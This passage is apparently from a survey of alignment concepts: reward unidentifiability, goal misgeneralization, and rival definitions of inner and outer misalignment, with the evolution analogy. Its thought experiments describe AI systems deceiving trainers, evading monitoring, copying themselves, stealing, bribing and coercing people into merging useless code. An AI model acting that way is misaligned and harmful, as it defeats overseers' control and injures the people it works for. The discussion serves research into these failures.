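Both Alice's true weights and the assistant's wrong ones meet all three. Her choices show that she dislikes stops compared with everything else, but not whether she likes or dislikes high prices. The reward is *unidentifiable* from this data, and more examples of the same kind would not help.

The same problem exists outside reinforcement learning. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different predictors that do about equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. One of its examples is a standard epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, and this rate is all that can be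 estimated from early data. An epidemic with β = 0.3 and D = 10 looks the same at first as one with β = 2.2 and D = 0.5, because both grow at a rate of 0.2. But the model predicts that about 30 percent of the population will be infected at the peak in the first case, and about 0.4 percent in the second. The forecast depends on the value of D at which the fitting procedure starts.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from a structural failure, in which the training data favour the wrong solution. For example, an image classifier for skin cancer relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks carried information that wasn't in the rest of the picture, so the best possible predictor on that data had to use them. This distinction is close to the one between incorrect and underspecified feedback, and it suggests a check, which is to repeat the training with different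 random seeds. Predictors that share a structural flaw should all fail in the same way, whereas underspecified ones may fail differently. A shared failure doesn't prove a structural flaw, though, because inductive biases can push every run towards the same wrong goal, as they did with the CoinRun agents of different teams.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) give the most exact version for goals in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Let U be the training objective, Ũ some other objective, and S the set of situations available for training (strictly, a set of probability distributions). Training is *ambiguous* between U and Ũ if the two objectives have the same optimal policies for every member of S. Ũ *substantially diverges* from U if, in some situation, every policy that is optimal for Ũ is very bad for U.

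Their lemma states that if both conditions hold, and if training may return any agent that is optimal on S, then it may return one whose goal misgeneralizes. The proof is short:

1. Take an agent that pursues Ũ optimally everywhere.
2. Because of the ambiguity, this agent is also optimal for U throughout S, so training may return it.
3. Because Ũ diverges from U, there is a situation outside S in which the agent does very badly by U.

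For Ana, U is reaching exits, Ũ is reaching red things, and the situation in the third step is a maze with a grey door and a lamp.

The lemma proves that such an outcome is possible, not that it is likely. The result depends mainly on the assumption that training may return *any* optimal agent, which ignores inductive biases. This assumption would not hold for a method with a known bias toward the intended goal, or for one that could inspect the agent's goal and reject the wrong one. The other way to avoid the outcome is to add a situation to S in which the best action differs between the two objectives.

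The definition of ambiguity is also looser than the red-door example, since it requires the same optimal policies but not the same rewards. If Ben's function gave 10 points for the door and an extra point for each step towards it, the best policy could stay the same while the learning algorithm received different rewards. Ana and Ben might then get different agents because of how Ben worded his function.

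Friedl and colleagues define goal misgeneralization relative to the training objective, U, whether or not the designers intended that objective. In Ben's case, U is reaching red things. His lamp-seeking agent pursues U perfectly in the new mazes, so by this definition its goal has not misgeneralized. The exit-seeking agent Ben wanted would count as misgeneralizing. The definition makes sense if the designers intended the training objective, but it can't settle a dispute about whether they did.

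Friedl and colleagues also prove two theorems about training from an evaluator's judgements, which clarify the effect of missing feedback. Suppose an AI system learns to report whether computer code is correct, and an engineer marks its answers. If the engineer makes mistakes in training that the system can learn to predict, every system that is optimal for this feedback will report what the engineer would think instead of what it believes itself. If the engineer would make mistakes only on harder code, which is left out of training and so gets no feedback, training may produce either such a system or an honest one, depending on inductive biases and chance.

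## Why do the terms "inner" and "outer" lead researchers to different labels?

Researchers often call specification gaming "outer misalignment" and goal misgeneralization "inner misalignment", but they define "outer" and "inner" in several incompatible ways. In 2023, Rohin Shah used a short quiz to show that even specialists can contradict themselves when they apply the words.

### The pull-request quiz

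Shah's quiz describes an AI system that writes pull requests, which are proposed code changes that other programmers review before merging. People tell the system in conversation what they want, and the system gets a reward when programmers judge a pull request useful and merge it. The programmers judge correctly throughout training. After release, the system builds "human farms", where it forces people to spend all day merging pull requests that only add useless print statements.

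We can call this the plain scenario. In the deception scenario, the system had also noticed that it was in training, and it wrote useful requests to make the programmers think it was helpful while it was already planning to take over.

Shah asked more than ten full-time alignment researchers about both scenarios. A majority called the plain scenario outer misalignment, and almost everyone called the deception scenario inner misalignment. But the deception scenario is just the plain scenario with more information. Anyone sure the deception scenario is inner misalignment should call the plain scenario inner or ambiguous, since its system may have been deceptive too.

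One could defend the two answers as best guesses. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10 percent chance that deception caused the failure in the plain scenario, and that the failure is outer otherwise. "Outer" is then her best answer until she hears about the deception. One commenter on Shah's essay reported reasoning roughly this way. However, this defence needs a reason to call the version without deception outer, even though the programmers never rewarded a bad pull request. Shah replied that the commenter's view makes sense if "outer" covers the choice of training situations as well as the reward, but that he would be surprised if more than one person in his survey had meant that.

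The quiz is mainly evidence about first impressions. Shah says that people changed their minds quickly when they discussed the scenarios, and he is much less confident that researchers are confused when they have time to think. The quiz was also informal, and he gives no exact counts.

### The quiz under each sorting rule

The objective-based rule depends on what the training reward would give for the useless requests, and researchers can describe that reward in two ways. If it measures a programmer's judgement of how well a request implements the desired feature, the useless requests score low and the failure is inner. If it measures whether a programmer merges the request, they score high and the failure is outer. Both descriptions fit the training equally well, because programmers merged exactly the requests that were good.

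The generalization-based rule avoids this problem because it uses only the feedback that the programmers actually gave. But it requires a definition of "good feedback", and Shah considers two:

- Good feedback rewards good outputs and doesn't reward bad ones. The programmers' feedback meets this standard in both scenarios, so both failures are inner.
- Good feedback rewards good outputs only if the system produced them for the right reasons. The programmers' feedback fails this standard in the deception scenario, because they rewarded requests that the system had written to trick them. That failure is therefore outer. The plain scenario is ambiguous because we don't know the system's reasons.

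The stricter standard makes outer alignment include work that researchers would traditionally count as inner alignment, because overseers must examine how the system reasons and work out whether it is deceiving them. In 2022, Shah and colleagues assumed that feedback depends only on outputs, and they listed interpretability, the study of what networks compute internally, as a possible way to select models that give good outputs for good reasons.

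Under the root-cause rule from Richard Ngo's *Outer vs inner misalignment*, both scenarios are "inner" if we judge outputs alone, since there were no incorrect rewards to cause the failure. Under the stricter standard, the rewards for deceptive requests were incorrect and may have been the main cause. Shah considers the root-cause rule an improvement for intuitive thinking but hard to make precise, because a failure often has no single root cause.

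| Rule | Plain scenario | Deception scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Objective-based, reward measures the judged quality of the request | Inner | Inner |
| Objective-based, reward measures whether someone merges it | Outer | Outer |
| Generalization-based, good feedback depends on outputs | Inner | Inner |
| Generalization-based, good feedback also depends on reasons | Ambiguous | Outer |
| Root-cause, judging outputs alone | Inner | Inner |

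Most of the researchers answered "outer" followed by "inner", but no row has that pattern. The row that distinguishes the scenarios is closer to "inner" followed by "outer".

There is also an argument for using neither label. Ngo puts reward tampering in its own category, because an agent that interferes with the reward process can get a high reward for behaviour that the untampered process would score very low. He says that manipulating human supervisors could count as tampering, and forcing programmers to merge requests looks like an extreme case of it. But he thinks manipulation is similar enough to other misbehaviour that "outer" and "inner" are adequate for most purposes.

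### The superhuman hacker

*Goal Misgeneralization*, which Shah had co-written the year before, describes a similar imagined case. A company trains a system to write pull requests and gives it internet access so that it can look things up. Programmers compare pairs of requests and say which one implements the feature better. The company trains a reward model, a network that imitates these judgements, and uses it to train the system. The system does so well that people soon apply it to larger projects.

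Its actual goal is to have people click the "merge" button. At first, the best way to do this is to write useful code. But as it reads the internet, it learns that it is a neural network and that researchers are monitoring it and would shut it down if it did something catastrophic. When it is confident that nobody will notice, it breaks into other computers, runs copies of itself there and steals billions of dollars. It uses the money to bribe people to merge its requests, whatever they contain, and empties the bank accounts of anyone who tries to stop it.

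Shah and colleagues consider the story quite implausible as written, but know of no concrete technical reason that rules out such a catastrophe. They present it as goal misgeneralization, which they equate with inner misalignment. Most of the researchers in the quiz gave the plain scenario the opposite label, although the system in it also ends up getting people to merge worthless code.

A difference between the two stories makes the paper's label easier to defend. In the quiz, a merge *is* the reward, so a forced merge arguably earns the reward. The hacker's training reward comes from a model that scores the code. Unless the company retrains that model on the bribed programmers' choices, the model would presumably keep giving useless code a low score, and the failure would then also count as misgeneralization under the objective-based rule. But the hacker is also aware of its overseers and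 plans to evade them, as in the deception scenario, which may be why "inner" sounds right to many readers.

### Hubinger's definition

The terms come from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues about *mesa-optimizers*, trained models that themselves search for ways to achieve some objective. The paper defined outer alignment as a match between the training objective and what the programmers intend, and inner alignment as a match between the mesa-optimizer's own objective and the training objective. Hubinger later said that these definitions were precise but covered only models that are optimizers, and that people, including himself, had begun to use the terms more broadly.

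He gave a broader definition of outer alignment in the discussion under John Wentworth's *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures*. An objective is outer aligned if every model that is optimal for it, given perfect optimization and unlimited data, is aligned. By "unlimited data" he means all the data from both training and later use. The definition therefore applies to the objective alone, regardless of which situations the designers trained on.

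In the maze example, Ben's reward for touching anything red is not outer aligned under Hubinger's definition, because with unlimited data it would still favour walking to lamps. Ana's reward for touching exit doors does not have this problem, so her agent's failure must have another cause.

Deception is always an inner failure under this definition. A deceptive model has to misbehave in some situation, or it would do no harm. Unlimited data includes that situation, so a model that misbehaves there isn't optimal for a good objective. One commenter objected that a model could give the correct output every time and still do harm, for instance if computing the output somehow hacked the computer the model was running on. The reply was that one can define "output" to include such effects.

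Another objection in the discussion is that even with unlimited data, the best answer can depend on which data is used. Suppose a model learns to detect cancer in MRI scans. With enough scans, identical images would recur, some from patients with cancer and some from patients without it, because a scan doesn't contain enough information to be certain. Say 60 percent of patients with a given image have cancer in the training data, but only 40 percent do in the hospital that uses the model. If the model must answer yes or no, the best answer is "yes" on the training data and "no" at the hospital. Combining the two sets doesn't help unless we also know how much weight to give each. For reinforcement learning, Hubinger proposes judging a policy by the environment it will actually encounter. He sees no problem in assuming away failures of generalization, because he wants to exclude them from outer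 alignment.

*Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (Hubinger, 2020), published after this discussion, arranges the terms in a diagram of problems and subproblems. Alignment in the broadest sense means that an agent doesn't do things we would judge to be bad. Outer alignment and "objective robustness" are further down the diagram. A system has objective robustness if it keeps pursuing the right objective in new situations. Inner alignment is one way to achieve this when the system is a mesa-optimizer. So outer and inner misalignment don't cover every failure. The CoinRun agent lacks objective robustness, but this is inner misalignment only if its network searches for ways to reach its objective, and nobody has shown that it does.

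In a response drafted for the Alignment Newsletter, a commenter on *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* welcomes the clear definitions but says they usually use the terms differently. The commenter expects performance to rise smoothly with compute, data and model size, and so doubts there will be a clear line between getting better at a task and getting better at pursuing the right objective.

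### Wentworth's argument

Wentworth judges the objective together with the training situations. For him, outer alignment means that good performance in training is a reliable sign of good performance in use for *every* system that training could produce, so a single exception makes it an outer failure.

His argument begins with the policy that training is supposed to find:

π* = argmax_π E_train[R | π]

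Here R is the total reward, E_train is the average over the training situations, and argmax picks out the policy π with the highest average. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Training returns a policy that behaves badly in use.
2. That policy either was optimal in training or it wasn't.
3. If it was optimal, the highest possible score went to a policy that nobody wanted. The objective, as applied in training, was wrong, and this is an outer failure.
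4. If it wasn't optimal, a better policy existed and training failed to find it. The search was at fault.

So if outer alignment holds, a harmful inner optimizer can result only from imperfect search. Wentworth concludes that inner alignment is conceptually easy, since we "just" have to optimize fully, although this may be very hard in practice. He describes a true inner failure as one where part of the system exploits the search process. For example, some genes make a parent more likely to pass on their copy than the alternative, so they can spread even if they make the organism slightly less fit.

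Hubinger classifies deception as an inner failure, but Wentworth classifies it as an outer failure if the deceptive model gets the highest possible reward in training. He blames the objective because it fully rewarded a system that would later do harm. He also classifies birth control as an outer failure of evolution, for much the same reason.

Ngo's main objection, in the replies to Wentworth's essay, is that almost every failure in use would then count as outer. Training never includes every situation that an agent will meet later, so one can always blame it for leaving out the dangerous ones. If training did include them and the agent still misbehaved, one could say that it included too few. Wentworth answered that he doesn't require training to match later use exactly, only that the training method be robust to the changes that matter. He gave methods that learn causes and effects as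 an example of how this might be possible.

Another commenter gave an extreme example, in which designers attach a 0 to everything an agent sees in training and a 1 to everything it sees afterwards. A policy could then behave well when it sees a 0 and badly when it sees a 1, and get a perfect score in training. On Wentworth's definition, adding this digit is an outer alignment failure, even if the reward function is perfect.

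Under a different test, proposed by Ngo, bad behaviour is an outer problem if the training reward function, or a natural extension of it, would have rewarded it highly. It is an inner problem if a mesa-optimizer deliberately chose it to further its own goals, and a mere robustness problem if neither applies. Wentworth tried to apply his argument to this definition too, saying that if the reward function would not have rewarded the behaviour highly, then training failed to optimize. But a low score in a new situation doesn't prove that the search failed in training. An agent that always runs right earns nothing for running past a moved coin, yet it could have been optimal on the ordinary levels.

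Wentworth eventually accepted that one could divide his version of outer alignment into two parts. The reward function should give good policies a high reward in the situations where people use them, and policies that do well in training should also do well there. Only the requirement on the reward function would keep the name "outer alignment", while the other would be robustness. In an update to his essay, he called his opponents' definitions reasonable but their names misleading. His main argument then became

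outer alignment + no generalization error + full optimization ⇒ alignment

He therefore gave up the label but still held that generalization can fail whether or not the model contains an optimizer. This seems right, and Hubinger agreed. But Ngo's objection is decisive for sorting failures, since a category that contains nearly everything can't separate CoinRun from the boat race.

### Judging the training feedback alone

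The generalization-based rule that Shah set out in 2023 considers the same training situations as Wentworth does, but its requirement for outer alignment is weaker. The feedback in those situations must have been good, but high-scoring policies don't all have to behave well elsewhere. Ana and Ben both meet this requirement because the only red things in the training mazes were exits.

One commenter under Wentworth's essay had proposed almost the same definition in 2020, using inner alignment to mean that the trained policy behaves well in use. The commenter concluded that inner alignment is then all we ultimately care about. Outer alignment is useful only as a way to get there, and a flawed reward wouldn't matter if it happened to produce a good policy. The same comment offers a variant in which outer alignment means good behaviour in training, and inner alignment means that behaviour in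 use is at least not catastrophic. In this version, an agent is useful if it is outer aligned and safe if it is inner aligned.

### Ngo's framings

Ngo's *Outer vs inner misalignment* (2022) offers several definitions without choosing one. The simplest, "Framing 1", refines the objective-based rule by counting a policy as aligned if it does what people want, even when it earns little reward. The exit-seeking agent that Ben wanted would therefore count as aligned under Framing 1, although Friedl and colleagues' definition counts it as misgeneralizing.

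Framing 1 works best when the new environment resembles the old one or the reward is very general. But the failures that worry Ngo most involve large changes, such as a move from simulation to the real world. Even human judges may then see several reasonable ways to extend the reward to the new environment, and the distinction between the two kinds of misalignment becomes unclear, as it does with the merge button.

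Framing 1.5, the root-cause rule, was Ngo's answer to this difficulty, since it doesn't depend on how anyone would score the policy in the new environment. Ngo expects incorrect rewards to be the main cause more often when the environments are similar, and inductive biases when they are very different. He calls this only a rough classification, since both contribute to everything a policy does. (He suggests measuring how far the training rewards would have to change to prevent the failure.)

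In Framing 2, Ngo turns from behaviour to the inside of the network. He defines a policy's goals as internal representations of features of outcomes that correlate strongly with how good the policy estimates those outcomes to be. As evidence that networks can represent outcomes, he cites DeepMind's agent for the video game Quake III, which had a neuron that activated when the other team took the agent's flag, though researchers don't know exactly how such neurons influence the agent's choices. A *final* goal is a feature that the policy values for its own sake, and a policy is misaligned when its final goals fit human preferences poorly. The misalignment is outer to the extent that different training rewards could have prevented it.

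A policy that has learned no goals is neither aligned nor misaligned under Framing 2. This may be true of the CoinRun agent, whose actor doesn't use the critic's estimates. If the actor has only learned to move right and contains no hidden estimates of its own, it has no goal in Ngo's sense, although its behaviour is a textbook example of inner misalignment under Framing 1.

The label can also change as technology improves. Ngo mentions speculative proposals to base rewards on a network's internal activity as well as its actions. If these work, designers could penalize deceptive thoughts, and more failures would count as "outer" because better rewards could have prevented them. He considers this an advantage because inner failures are easier to fix once they become visible mistakes in the rewards.

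The following table applies four of these definitions to the maze agents and to a deceptive model. It assumes that the deceptive model got the highest possible reward in training for good outputs, and that its reward function would give its later misbehaviour a low score.

| Definition | Ana's agent | Ben's agent | Deceptive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger: the objective with unlimited data | Not outer; inner if the agent is a mesa-optimizer | Outer | Inner |
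| Wentworth, before his concession: the objective and the training situations | Outer | Outer | Outer |
| Shah's generalization-based rule, judging outputs alone | Inner | Inner | Inner |
| Ngo's Framing 1: the reward for the bad behaviour | Inner | Outer | Inner |

Researchers who use different rows can agree on every fact about Ana's agent and still disagree about the label. However, this can't explain the quiz results, because the same people gave combinations of labels that no single row allows.

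### Stories about training and stories about thinking

Shah suspects that people choose a label based on how the failure is described. A failure sounds "outer" if the description covers only the training process, and "inner" if it explains how the trained model's thinking leads to disaster. This correctly predicts the answers to the quiz, because only the deception scenario includes the system's plans. It also fits an older use of the words, in which the training algorithm is an "outer" optimizer and the model it produces may be an "inner" one.

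But this habit doesn't work as a way of sorting failures, because in most of them a training process produced a bad model and that model then did something harmful. One can explain the CoinRun failure by saying that the training levels always had the coin at the right end, or by saying that the agent had come to favour moving right.

Some people also call a failure inner if the model knowingly deceives people and outer if it doesn't. This usage fits the quiz less well, since a careful person following it would answer "ambiguous" for the plain scenario. Shah also thinks it would be a poor way to categorize catastrophes, because he expects the vast majority of them to involve deception. He recommends saying "deceptive" and "non-deceptive" instead.

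The researchers may also have assumed that Shah had told them everything relevant, and reasonably inferred that there was no deception because he hadn't mentioned any. Shah finds this plausible but thinks it is probably wrong. People normally describe what an AI system does without knowing how it reasons, so listeners can infer little from a description that leaves the reasoning out. These explanations are all guesses, and his survey can't show which is right. One could test the guess about storytelling by giving people the same facts in two versions, one that begins with the training and one that begins with the model's plans.

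### Should researchers drop the sorting?

Shah advises against classifying failures in general as outer or inner. He accepts that some cases are clear but thinks many aren't. He would keep the distinction only as a rough way to organize a plan. Developers would first decide what counts as good feedback and build a process that provides it, then look for new situations in which the system would behave badly and fix those problems. Even there, he would avoid the words "outer" and "inner" and talk directly about the quality of the feedback, the range of the training data, and what the model knows that its overseers don't.

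In the deception scenario, this would mean saying that the programmers judged the code correctly, that training never gave the system a chance to take people captive and get away with it, and that the system knew about a plan that the programmers didn't. Neither label would add anything to that description.

In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Alex Turner (2022) instead criticizes the strategy of writing an objective that captures what people want, training a system on it, and making the system care only about that objective. He thinks each step is either needlessly difficult or rests on an unnecessary assumption.

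Suppose we want a system that makes diamonds, and we train it to seek high scores from a judge who estimates how many diamonds a plan will produce. If the training works perfectly, the system's goal is high scores, not diamonds. It will therefore look for plans that fool the judge, and Turner is 95 percent confident that such plans will always exist. He would prefer a system whose goal is to make diamonds.

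Turner also denies that a reward has to represent the final goal. He compares it to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws, even though that isn't the final goal. He argues that human values didn't arise from people coming to care only about the brain's reward signals either. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends isn't trying to trigger those signals, even if past rewards helped shape his loyalty.

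In one example from Turner's essay, a trainer watches an AI system through one-way glass and presses a reward button whenever it solves a maze and touches a gold coin. The trainer would also press the button for a convincing fake video, and the rewards fit "touch metal discs" as well as "touch gold coins". If the system nevertheless ends up caring about gold coins, these flaws do no harm and there is no failure to label. Turner wrote the example as a dialogue with Hubinger, who confirmed that it represented his views reasonably well. In the dialogue, Hubinger accepts the point in principle but expects that, in practice, the trainer would need to provide more rewards, for example to rule out silver coins.

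Turner's argument is stronger against the strategy than against using the terms to sort failures. He says he doesn't object equally to everything people have called outer and inner alignment, and he thinks it is fine to reward a chess program just for winning. He also grants that designers can control a reward function much better than they can control what a network learns from it, which is a practical reason to examine the two separately. But he has some support from people who helped shape the terms. He quotes Hubinger as saying that their biggest mistake was to presume that the right way to build an aligned model is to find an aligned objective and then a model that optimizes for it. In an interview Turner also quotes, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano says that he uses the words mostly for a two-step plan of this kind, and that one can't generally look at a system and divide it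 into an outer and an inner part.

The best defence of the distinction came from a commenter on Shah's essay, who would keep it for systems whose feedback depends only on their behaviour. On this view, a failure is outer if at some point in training the system did something its programmers didn't want and got a reward anyway. That didn't happen in either quiz scenario, so both failures are inner. This is the generalization-based rule with the output standard for good feedback, and it gives consistent answers without guesses about what rewards people *would* have given.

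The same commenter thinks that training on behaviour alone is almost certainly a terrible plan for advanced AI, and that "inner" and "outer" lose their meaning once feedback also depends on a system's thoughts. Shah replied that the definition could cover such cases by requiring the right action for the right reasons. He doubts its usefulness, because most real failures will involve some bad feedback and some bad generalization. The rule's lack of a threshold for bad feedback is therefore a serious problem for cases like InstructGPT, but not for CoinRun, where no reward was wrong.

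## Are contraception and a taste for sweets gaming or misgeneralization?

Researchers often explain goal misgeneralization by analogy with human evolution. Natural selection corresponds to the training process, reproductive fitness to the training reward, and human desires to the learned goals. Fitness here is roughly how well an organism's genes spread through its own offspring and those of its relatives. People who use contraception or calorie-free sweeteners satisfy desires for sex and sweet food without the children or the energy that used to follow. Most writers call this misgeneralization, but the label depends on which training process one considers and on what stands in for a designer's intentions.

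### The usual verdict

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes evolution as an optimizer that produced other optimizers. Plants and most other organisms only follow heuristics that selection built into them. Humans also search for ways to reach their goals, so they can do things that are entirely new in evolutionary terms, such as building computers. But people rarely care how common their genes are in the population, and new behaviour that serves their goals may reduce their fitness. The paper gives the decision not to have children as a possible example.

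Langosco and colleagues use the same example to explain why a system might learn a proxy. Most people care more about food and love than about how many descendants they have. Such proxies are often simpler than the real objective or "denser", meaning they give feedback more often. For example, a person eats several times a day but has only a few children in a lifetime.

Contraception is usually classed as misgeneralization, and it counts as such under both sorting rules. It meets the objective-based rule because it scores low on fitness. It meets the generalization-based rule because the feedback in ancestral conditions was correct, since people who wanted sex tended to have more children.

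The two examples fail in slightly different ways. Hubinger and colleagues call a goal "side-effect aligned" if pursuing it directly causes success on the training objective. In their example, a cleaning robot whose goal is to sweep dusty floors keeps them clean until it discovers that it can scatter the dust and sweep it up again. The desire for sex is similar because sex caused pregnancy, and contraception removes that effect. A sweet taste, however, did not itself provide energy. Eating sugar caused both the taste and the energy, and a sweetener produces the taste without the sugar.

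### Why selection would favour a proxy

Hubinger and colleagues give two reasons why people don't simply want to spread their genes. The first is that pursuing this goal would take a lot of calculation. A child who cared only about fitness would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers the chance of reproducing twenty years later, whereas a child who dislikes pain avoids stubbing a toe without working this out. The second is that early humans could not learn about DNA from anything they saw or heard, so their genome would have had to contain a ready-made model of it. A liking for food is much easier to specify because it relates directly to what the senses detect.

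Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, tested the general idea in simulations. They separate fitness, F, from the reward r that an agent learns from during its life. The best reward is the one that leads to the highest average fitness:

r* = argmax_r E[F(h)]

Here h is the full history of an agent that learns from r in an environment drawn from some range of environments. Fitness is one of the candidate rewards, so r* can't do worse than fitness, and the experiments show how much better it can do.

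In one of them, the agent lives for 10,000 steps on a 3 by 3 grid whose rows are dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and the agent can see it only from that cell. Eating the worm adds 1 to the agent's fitness, and a new worm then appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The agent plans with a world model that it learns as it goes. The model assumes that the current observation contains everything relevant, so it doesn't keep track of which corridors the agent has already checked, and it predicts worms where the agent found them before.

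Singh and colleagues searched for the best reward of the form

r = β_F · φ + β_c · (1 − 1/c)

where φ is 1 if the agent has just eaten and 0 otherwise, and c is the number of steps since it last took the same action in the same state. The second term rewards the agent for doing things it hasn't done recently.

| Reward | β_F | β_c | Average worms eaten per lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
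| None, so the agent moves at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best reward found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The agent rewarded only for eating usually got stuck and did far worse than one that moved at random. The agent with the best reward ate about 376 times as many worms as the agent rewarded only for eating, even though its reward gave most weight to novelty. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis apply the same idea to engineering. They claim that a designer can often get more from a limited agent by giving it a well-chosen goal that differs from the designer's own.

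A desire for food or sex is worth having only if the agent lacks a full understanding of how the world works. Singh and colleagues quote an economics paper by Samuelson and Swinkels, who argue that an agent with that understanding would do strictly better if it just maximized its expected number of descendants.

The experiment explains why selection would produce proxies, but it doesn't show one failing after the world changes, because the agents lived in the same range of environments the search had used to choose their rewards. A second experiment comes a little closer. Its agents had to open boxes to get food, and in one version the boxes stayed empty for the first half of each agent's life. The best reward encouraged agents to open boxes anyway, which gave them practice for later. Some other rewards led agents to keep the boxes open even more of the time, but these agents neglected to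 eat. The search could reject those rewards because the neglect already lowered fitness in the environments it sampled. Selection had no such opportunity with contraceptive pills, because they didn't exist in ancestral environments.

### Wentworth's opposite verdict

John Wentworth opens *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* by claiming that birth control is an outer failure and masturbation an inner one. This follows from his view that the training situations are part of the objective. Wanting birth control did not harm our ancestors' fitness because they had none to use, so selection did not remove the desire. The objective was fitness in the ancestral environment, which differs from fitness in the modern one. Wentworth compares this to a virus that spreads quickly among the rodents of one Pacific island but does badly on the mainland. The virus has no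 goals, so its failure can't come from having the wrong goal.

Masturbation was available to our ancestors. Wentworth presumes that it was wasteful, but not wasteful enough for selection to eliminate it quickly. He thinks people probably wouldn't masturbate if selection had reached the optimum for ancestral conditions. The fault in this case was therefore incomplete optimization rather than a bad objective.

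One commenter, who had no medical education and said they were guessing, questioned the biology. Sperm cells have a limited lifespan, so releasing them when sex isn't available may waste nothing. Getting rid of old cells might also make a later child healthier. The commenter recalled research that linked frequent ejaculation to a lower risk of prostate cancer, but didn't know whether the finding had been replicated or showed cause and effect.

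If the guesses are right, masturbation may have cost our ancestors no fitness, and there is no failure to classify. If they are wrong, masturbation still fits neither category, because goal misgeneralization requires a change of circumstances and specification gaming requires a high score on the objective. It would be more like the behaviour of an agent whose training stopped too early. Birth control is the more useful comparison for AI either way. A reply to Wentworth's essay points out that almost all plausible dangers from AI involve capabilities the system didn't have in training, whereas people could already masturbate in ancestral times.

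### Two training processes

Selection shapes what people want, and so does learning during a person's lifetime. Singh and colleagues compare innate rewards, such as pleasant tastes, to the reward function in reinforcement learning. The brain learns to predict these rewards, much as the critic in the CoinRun agent learned to predict points, and the predictions guide later choices. For example, selection made sweetness rewarding, and a person learns from experience to prefer one brand of lemonade.

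In learning over a lifetime, a sweetener earns the innate reward without providing energy. If we treat nutrition as the intended objective, this is specification gaming, much like the robot arm that flipped a brick instead of stacking it. The brick's height was a proxy for stacking, as sweetness is for energy. In natural selection, the innate reward is itself the product of training. This makes the taste for sweeteners a case of proxy misgeneralization, because the reward led people to good food while sweet things contained sugar but stopped doing so reliably once chemists separated sweetness from sugar.

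| | Selection | Learning in one lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward | Reproductive fitness | Innate rewards such as a sweet taste |
| What training produces | Innate rewards and ways of learning | Habits, tastes and plans |
| Drinking a calorie-free sweetener | Misgeneralization, if it lowers fitness | Gaming, if the taste was "for" nutrition |
| Using contraception | Misgeneralization | Gaming, if the pleasure of sex was "for" children |

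The same drink can involve both failures. Even within one lifetime, the label may change after the first sip. Someone who has only had sugared drinks may pick up a diet version because it looks the same. Under the generalization-based rule, this first choice is misgeneralization because no wrong feedback has occurred yet. Once the brain rewards the taste, it has received misleading feedback, and a habit that grows from that feedback is closer to gaming.

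A diet drink may not meet the table's condition about fitness. It provides no energy, but a person who already eats too much may be better off without that energy. In that case, the drink bypasses the old function of sweetness without reducing fitness, so there is no failure of selection to explain. Contraception is a stronger example because it directly prevents births.

Contraception is a weaker example of gaming within a lifetime. Sex with contraception still earns whatever innate reward sex provides, but people usually choose contraception as part of a plan for their health, their finances or the size of their family. Judged by those plans, it works as intended.

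### An objective without a designer

The words "for" and "intended" are a problem here because natural selection has no intentions. *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, an essay criticizing this use of evolution, raises this as the obvious objection, but accepts that one can restate the analogy without referring to purpose by treating fitness as a score that selection tends to increase.

If this repair requires fitness to serve as both the intended objective and the training reward, the two cannot differ, and every competent failure in a new environment must count as misgeneralization. The usual verdict therefore follows partly from how the analogy is set up.

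Adding an imaginary designer changes the answer. Suppose that, a hundred thousand years ago, someone wanted to create humans who would leave many descendants. She gave them a brain that learns and wrote its innate rewards herself, with positive rewards for sugar and sex and a negative one for injury. She tested the humans on the savannah, adjusted the rewards until they had plenty of children, and left them alone. Her rewards would still score sex with contraception highly, so the objective-based rule now classifies using contraception as specification gaming. The generalization-based rule classifies it as misgeneralization for the first people to use it, because all the feedback on the savannah had been correct. These humans could be identical to real ones. The designer is in the same position as Ben in the maze example.

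It is also unclear what the score measures. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that selection favours inherited traits, and that the DNA molecules encoding them matter only as carriers. If the molecules themselves mattered, organisms would gain by filling their cells with spare copies of their genome. This would burden many animals very little, but they generally don't do it. On this view, parents who hope to pass on some of their traits care about something close to fitness, even if they have never thought about genes.

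### What the analogy can support about AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use sweeteners and contraception as warnings in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its thesis is that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that a taste for sugar and fat led people to eat healthily until they invented fast food and Oreos. Better technology turned a small difference between what people pursued and what was good for them into a large one, and he expects the same to happen with AI systems that seem helpful today.

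Critics object that this compares AI training with the wrong process. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Steven Byrnes distinguishes an outer algorithm from the inner algorithm it edits. For an AI system that plays Pac-Man, the outer algorithm is the training method and the inner one is the trained player. For humans, the outer algorithm is natural selection and the inner one is the brain, which is itself a powerful learner. Byrnes doubts that AI developers will use an automatic search like evolution to design such a learner. Quintin Pope makes a related criticism in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, which disputes the argument that AI capabilities will suddenly outrun the training process because human capabilities outran evolution.

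The same criticism applies to values. Training adjusts the network itself, whereas selection can only adjust a genome. The genome sets up a brain that learns from its own experience, so the closer human counterpart of AI training would be a single lifetime. That comparison is more encouraging, because people's values are usually closely related to what they have found rewarding. Someone who grew up loving dogs is unlikely to want a future without them. But a learner doesn't necessarily adopt its reward as its goal, as Turner's example of the soldier and the grenade illustrates.

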